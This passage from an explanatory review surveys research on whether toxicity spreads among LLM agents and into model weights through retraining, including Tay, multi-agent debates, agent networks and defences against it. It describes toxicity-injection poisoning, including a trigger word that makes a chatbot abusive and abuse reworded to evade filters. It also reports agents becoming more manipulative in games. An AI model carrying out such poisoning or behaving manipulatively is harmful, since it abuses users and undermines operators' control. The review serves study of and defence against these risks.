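The experiment also used two small models from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about the agents people run now. Detoxify scored the seed posts, the summaries and the replies, and its scores also triggered the cleaning and selected the training pairs. It gives high scores to profanity whatever the writer's purpose, so a later agent that quoted the insult to object to it could have been counted as toxic. People could read a few hundred of the later messages to find out how often that happened. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with other models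 or another classifier.

The researchers could easily add a direct test by putting each summary from the 200 pairs of final summaries into a fresh agent's memory and having that agent answer neutral posts by strangers.

### Hostile agents in other discussions

Other experiments have put a hostile agent among civil ones, but most measured something other than the spread of toxicity. In *The High Cost of Incivility* (Mangold, 2025), pairs of agents debated topics such as gun control until one was convinced or a moderator found that they agreed. Telling one agent to be rude made the debates 20 to 25 percent longer. *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) added two models and found larger effects. With a heavily toxic participant, debates took 74 percent longer for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 143 percent longer for a small Mistral model. The toxic agent also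 won about 60 to 75 percent of debates, depending on the model.

Neither study scored the civil agent's messages for toxicity. An agent told to be hostile may be slower to concede, which would explain both why debates run longer and why it wins, so the extra length isn't evidence that the civil agent became rude. Mangold's impression was that civil agents spent the extra turns restating their arguments, clearing up misunderstandings and calming things down. If that is typical, they mostly didn't mirror the abuse. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold plan to analyse how toxic behaviour appears in the transcripts, which could show whether the civil agents became toxic too.

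Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, placed one unkind and uncooperative agent in an otherwise ordinary team and counted the milestones the team completed. A team of GPT-4o agents doing research completed 10.5 milestones without such an agent, 9.7 when it came first in the team and 4.2 when it came second. The milestone counts for these mixed teams don't show whether the other agents turned hostile.

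*Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) measured whether toxicity spreads in online discussions simulated with six open models of 7 to 70 billion weights. Each participant had a 30 percent chance of being told to act as a troll, and the others didn't know who the trolls were. With ordinary instructions, the other participants stayed civil regardless of how many trolls there were. Their toxicity rose with the number of trolls only when their instructions encouraged them to react to toxic comments, and those instructions made them more toxic even in discussions without trolls.

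This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o mini result, where a single hostile agent was enough. Differences in the experiments' models, classifiers or prompts could explain the discrepancy. Tsirmpas and colleagues show how much the prompt can matter. Wang and colleagues gave the later agents the role of an "engaged user" on a political forum, which may imply someone who argues back. If so, the role caused part of the spread. Testing several neutral roles would show how general their result is.

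Mirroring can easily look like a lasting change, as a simulation by Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) shows in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*. They ran 30 agents on a model without safety training and found a correlation of 0.39 between the toxicity of a message and that of its replies. When they put the five most toxic agents together with the least toxic one, the agents became more toxic than they had been in the full group, because they had more toxic messages to answer. The agents had no memory of earlier posts or comments in these unmoderated runs. Each saw only its profile and either a topic for a new post or, when replying, the message it was answering and the post that opened the thread.

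The same simulation also used memory to make agents less toxic. In a parallel version, a moderator warned agents that wrote something toxic, and the warning stayed in their memory. When the moderator adapted the warning to the agent, total toxicity fell by 8 to 11 percent in four of five runs and didn't change in the fifth. A stored sentence can evidently affect what an agent writes later in other threads, at least when it is about the agent's own conduct.

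There is some evidence that traits other than toxicity can spread between agents. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that alarm can spread through a simulated crowd of agents, though not with every model. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had agents answer yes-or-no personality questions before and after three-player games in which they could cooperate or betray one another. Llama-3.3-70B's share of manipulative ("Machiavellian") answers rose by 6 percentage points after games against ordinary opponents, and by 36 points when one opponent had instructions to win by any means. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rises were 14 and 25 points, while gpt-oss-120b hardly changed and Qwen2.5-72B became less manipulative in both cases.

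Chang and colleagues didn't measure toxic text, and an agent can behave ruthlessly without using toxic language. But unlike the discussion experiments, their study followed the game with questions about something else. Playing with badly behaved players affected how two of the four models answered. However, the whole game was still in context, so the result doesn't show that the effect would persist once the game was no longer there.

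## Can exposure to toxic text change the model itself?

In the experiments with memory summaries and games, the hostile text or some trace of it was still in the model's context. A change in the weights would outlast both the context and the memory, but the weights change only if someone trains the model on what it read.

How soon toxic text can change a model depends on how often the model is retrained. Operators of some chatbots regularly retrain them on recent conversations, so one user's insult can affect the chatbot's answers to other people a few weeks later. Other models keep the same weights until the developer trains a new version, so a hostile post can have an effect only if it gets into the training data for that version. Experiments show fairly clearly that training on users' abuse can make a chatbot more toxic, but it is much less clear whether this happens with the amount of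 abuse a deployed model normally receives.

### What happened to Tay

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from the people it talked to. Some of them sent it racist and sexist messages, and Tay began posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

The record does not establish that users corrupted Tay, although it is the usual example of a chatbot corrupted that way. Many of its worst tweets came from a "repeat after me" feature, in which a user dictated a sentence and Tay posted it. This is prompted toxicity and requires no learning. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built the feature or Tay had picked it up from users. Other tweets were not dictated. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up", which it may have taken from other users that day or from text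 it had learned before its release.

Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but published little about how Tay learned. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) counts Tay among the chatbots that train on their conversations after release, but also notes how little technical information came out. Tay's weights may have changed within those 16 hours. It may also have stored users' phrases and reused them, which would be a form of memory.

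It is also unclear what share of Tay's tweets were offensive and whether that share rose during the day. Tay posted 96,000 tweets, and default toxicity alone could account for some of the offensive ones. Tay may well have absorbed toxicity, but the public evidence is not enough to establish that it did.

### Chatbots that train on their own conversations

Weeks and colleagues tested this kind of learning under controlled conditions. They used two chatbots, one based on a small language model called BART, with 140 million weights, and a 400-million-weight version of BlenderBot, which Si and colleagues had tested in a smaller size. Each chatbot held 24,000 conversations with users simulated by chatbots. The researchers then trained each chatbot further on a random half of the exchanges, treating the user's message as the correct reply to whatever came before it, so that the chatbot learned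 to talk like its users.

In some runs, a certain share of the conversations included an abusive user. Afterwards, the researchers gave the retrained chatbots new conversations, some harmless and some toxic, and counted toxic replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that were toxic when a chatbot had written the abusive users' messages.

| Conversations with abuse | BART, harmless input | BART, toxic input | BlenderBot, harmless input | BlenderBot, toxic input |
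|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 37.8 | 2.7 | 24.4 |
| 30% | 22.0 | 60.5 | 7.6 | 40.1 |

In the first row, the control, training on civil conversations left both chatbots civil, so the abuse caused the increase in toxicity. Mirroring can't explain the toxic replies in the harmless test conversations, because those conversations contained no hostile text. Stored text can't explain them either, because the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. This is absorbed toxicity in the strict sense, and it is much better evidence than anything from Chirper.ai or Moltbook.

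The effect on harmless conversations was large only when abuse was very common in the training data. Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.9 percent of user messages on Chatbot Arena mistreated the assistant, so the 1 percent row is probably closest to ordinary traffic. In that row, the BART chatbot wrote about six toxic replies to 5,000 harmless inputs, compared with none in the control. Most of the increase was in its replies to toxic inputs, with about 480 toxic replies to 5,000 inputs, compared with 32 in the control.

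The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers' classifier missed about a third of toxic texts in tests. They suspect BlenderBot did better because its developers had trained it on conversations that show empathy and other good qualities. But BlenderBot is also nearly three times as large as the BART chatbot, and two models are too few to tell which difference mattered. Both models are far smaller than the ones people use now, and simulated users may be easier to learn from than real ones.

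Weeks and colleagues also showed that toxicity can depend on a trigger. After 30 percent of the conversations had paired a chosen word with abuse, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 90 percent of harmless inputs containing the word and 3 percent of those without it. BlenderBot resisted this version of the attack but not a variant. Testing with neutral posts would miss most of this change unless a post happened to contain the word.

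### Learning when to be abusive

Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model in *Optimus*. They trained LLaMA-2-Chat, an aligned model with 7 billion weights, on 40,000 exchanges, 30 percent of which had an offensive reply. Afterward, 50.8 percent of its replies to toxic inputs were toxic, compared with 8.8 percent after the same training without offensive replies. The share for harmless inputs stayed at about zero.

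The training examples probably explain the difference from the 2023 results. Model size can't, because Cheruvu and colleagues got the same near-zero rate on harmless inputs with a BART chatbot. In the 2023 experiment, abusive users broke into friendly conversations, so the chatbots were trained on many insulting replies to harmless remarks. In *Optimus*, the offensive replies came from datasets of Reddit threads and of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, while the harmless inputs always had harmless replies. The models seem to have learned when abusive replies are usual, as well as how to write them.

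If an operator trained an agent's model on a month of quarrels, the agent might still reply politely to the tomato post but be far more abusive than before in the next hostile thread. It would not have absorbed toxicity by the definition used here, which is based on replies to neutral posts, but it would have gained a lasting tendency to mirror hostility. Researchers would have to test the agent on hostile posts as well to detect this tendency.

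*Optimus* also tested subtler failures, such as agreeing with a hateful statement, giving a biased opinion or overlooking signs that a user might harm themselves. When such replies made up 10 percent of the training data, LLaMA-2-Chat's rate of toxic replies rose from 13.1 to 59.6 percent. Many of these replies contain no insult or threat, so they would not count as toxic by the usual definition.

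### What filters can prevent

An operator can try to remove the abuse before training. The table shows how well this worked for the BART chatbot of Weeks and colleagues when 30 percent of the conversations contained abuse, measured by the percentage of replies that were toxic. "Disguised" means the attacker reworded the abuse to get past toxicity classifiers.

| Defence | Plain abuse, harmless input | Plain abuse, toxic input | Disguised abuse, harmless input | Disguised abuse, toxic input |
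|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 60.5 | 18.7 | 56.8 |
| Researchers' own filter on training data | 0 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 36.7 |
| Perspective filter on training data | 0.04 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 31.0 |
| Own filter on training data and on replies | 0 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 18.2 |

Filtering worked well against plain abuse. The results for the researchers' own filter slightly overstate its effect, because the same classifier selected the training data and scored the replies. It would tend to miss the same kinds of abuse in both. The Perspective row avoids this problem and still shows a large reduction.

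Disguised abuse got through much more often. The filter had also been trained on the kind of abuse the attackers used. A filter trained on insults alone caught 70 percent of the toxic messages sent to the BART chatbot, instead of 97 percent. The researchers did not study whether an operator could identify the abusive accounts and ignore everything they write, which might work better against a small group of trolls.

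Cheruvu and colleagues tried three classifiers for flagging toxic exchanges in LLaMA-2-Chat's training data. When they deleted the flagged exchanges, between 28 and 38 percent of the model's replies to toxic inputs were still toxic after training. Replacing each flagged reply with a stock apology reduced this to between 1 and 7 percent, probably because deletion leaves the abusive exchanges that the classifier missed as the model's main examples of how to answer a hostile message, whereas replacement adds many better examples. Replacements written to suit the conversation made the chatbot more coherent than stock apologies did, but more of its replies were toxic, up to 27.5 percent with OpenAI's classifier.

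The full *Optimus* method then adds preference training, with the replacement as the preferred answer and the original abuse as the rejected one. This brought the toxicity of LLaMA-2-Chat below that of the clean control in every combination except OpenAI's classifier with tailored replies, where 15.4 percent of the model's replies were still toxic.

### Junk posts, agents' posts and wrong answers

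Other experiments trained models on text that was low-quality or strange rather than abusive. Most of them measured something other than toxicity, though people often cite them as evidence that bad text corrupts a model.

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) further trained language models on junk posts from Twitter/X, chosen either because they were short and very popular or because they were written in an attention-seeking style. It trained other models on control posts from the same site to separate the effect of junk from the effect of further training. The paper reports a lasting cognitive decline, which is a different outcome from toxicity. Neither selection method was based on abuse, so the junk posts were not necessarily toxic.

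In an experiment more relevant to agents, Brach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an aligned open model, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts. They compared it with the original model and with copies trained on the same number of Reddit posts. On a test of whether a model prefers true answers to popular falsehoods, the original scored 36.6 percent, the most heavily trained Moltbook version 18.7 percent, and the matching Reddit version 21.4 percent. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from training on social media posts, whether AI agents or people wrote them.

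Brach and colleagues also had another language model rate the answers for alignment on a scale of up to 100. The original model scored 93, and a medium amount of training lowered the score to 80 with Moltbook posts and 75 with Reddit posts. They describe this as a consistent decline, but the margins of error were about 15 points, and the most heavily trained Moltbook version scored 92.5, almost the same as the original. They report no toxicity scores for the trained models. Even with such scores, Reddit would be an imperfect control because it also contains toxic posts. A better control would be the same Moltbook data with the toxic posts removed.

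One experiment did measure toxicity, though its training data contained no abuse. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, trained GPT-4o on 100 trivia questions with wrong answers, such as that the Amazon runs through Egypt. They gave the model 150 provocative prompts about subjects such as religion and gender, drew ten answers to each, and kept the highest Perspective score. The average of these scores rose from 0.18 to 0.26. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, it rose from 0.20 to 0.32. Asked to comment on the importance of feminism, the retrained Gemini model wrote "Men are superior to women."

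They suggest that a model which learns to give false facts may go on to give distorted moral judgments. But they compared it only with the untrained models, and shorter answers could explain part of the increase. They scored each prompt and answer as one text, and the trivia answers were only a few words long. In a related experiment, they noticed that such training makes models answer very briefly. For example, a provocative question might score 0.4 by itself, and several polite sentences after it might bring the combined score down to 0.2. If the model learns to answer in three words, the combined score may rise towards 0.4 even when those words are harmless. Training another copy on short, correct answers would show how much of the increase came from brevity.

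A follow-up, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), comes closer to that control. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers. A language model then rated how harmful their answers to provocative prompts were on a scale from 0 to 1, again keeping the worst of ten. The average rose from 0.07 to 0.71, then fell to 0.43 after the researchers trained the same models on correct answers to the original questions.

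Training on correct answers lowered the score, so the errors in the first set probably mattered, and brevity can't be the only cause. But the researchers didn't train a fresh model on the correct answers alone, and their measure of harm includes dangerous advice as well as insults. A change in the weights can also be hard to reverse. After the second round of training, the largest model mostly recovered, from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller ones stayed much more harmful than they had been at first.

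Even a small amount of further training on non-toxic text can undo developers' earlier reductions in a model's toxicity, according to *Fine-Tuning Can Accidentally Make AI More Toxic, Study Finds*. This fits the evidence that safety training mostly suppresses the capacity for toxic text rather than removing it.

These results make it harder to tell why retraining changed a model's behavior. If an operator retrains a model on a month of an agent's conversations and the agent becomes ruder, the cause may be insults or wrong answers in those conversations, or the extra training itself. To find out, the operator would have to repeat the training without the toxic messages, as Weeks and colleagues effectively did with their control runs.

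### From agents' posts to the next model

Toxic text can also reach a model's weights without an attacker or a chatbot that learns from its users. Agents post on a public site such as Moltbook, a program that collects web pages for training data copies the posts, and a developer trains a new model on them. Agents running on that model then post too. Brach and colleagues point out that much of this text isn't labeled as AI-written, and that developers routinely collect social media posts without checking where they came from. Moltbook posts link to Moltbook more often than to any other site, which could lead these programs to collect more of it.

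Whether this loop raises toxicity depends on how toxic the agents' posts are compared with the text they replace. Let *h* be the toxic share of human-written training text, *a* the toxic share of what agents write, and *s* the share of the training data that agents wrote. The toxic share of the training data is then *sa* + (1 − *s*)*h*. Suppose each new generation of agents writes toxic text at *g* times that rate, so that

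next *a* = *g* × [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*h*]

If *gs* is below 1, toxicity settles at *g*(1 − *s*)*h* / (1 − *gs*). If *gs* is above 1, toxicity grows with each generation until nearly all the text is toxic or somebody intervenes.

GPT-2 gives a rough estimate of *g*. About 4.3 percent of its training documents were toxic, as were about 1.6 percent of the short texts it wrote without a prompt, so *g* was around 0.4. With *h* at 4 percent and no agent-written text in the training data, agents with this *g* would write toxic text 1.6 percent of the time. If agents wrote half of the training data, the rate would settle at 1 percent, because their text is toxic less often than human text and dilutes it. Alignment training should reduce *g* further.

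If agents write half the training data, toxicity can grow without limit only if they write toxic text more than twice as often as it appears in that data. This is possible, since some models wrote more toxic replies than the people they were imitating. Hostile personas and hostile threads could also raise this ratio, *g*. But most studies of Moltbook found a fairly friendly network, and Brach and colleagues expect the loop to reinforce agreeable, approval-seeking language more than abuse.

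Posts from agent networks would also still be a small share of the data developers use to train a model from scratch. The Moltbook posts in the dataset contain about 23 million tokens, roughly 0.002 percent of a trillion-token training set. They would matter more in later training on a smaller, more specialised collection, or if the company behind an agent network trained its own model mostly on the network's posts. That company would be doing much the same as the operators of chatbots that learn from their users, and filtering would matter just as much.

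Brach and colleagues treat the loop as a risk but don't show that it has made any model more toxic. To show that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same data, except that one copy would get human posts in place of the agents' posts, and then score the toxicity of both on neutral prompts. Brach and colleagues' experiment did most of this, and they have released the Moltbook and Reddit versions of Qwen, so other researchers could measure the toxicity of both without training anything.
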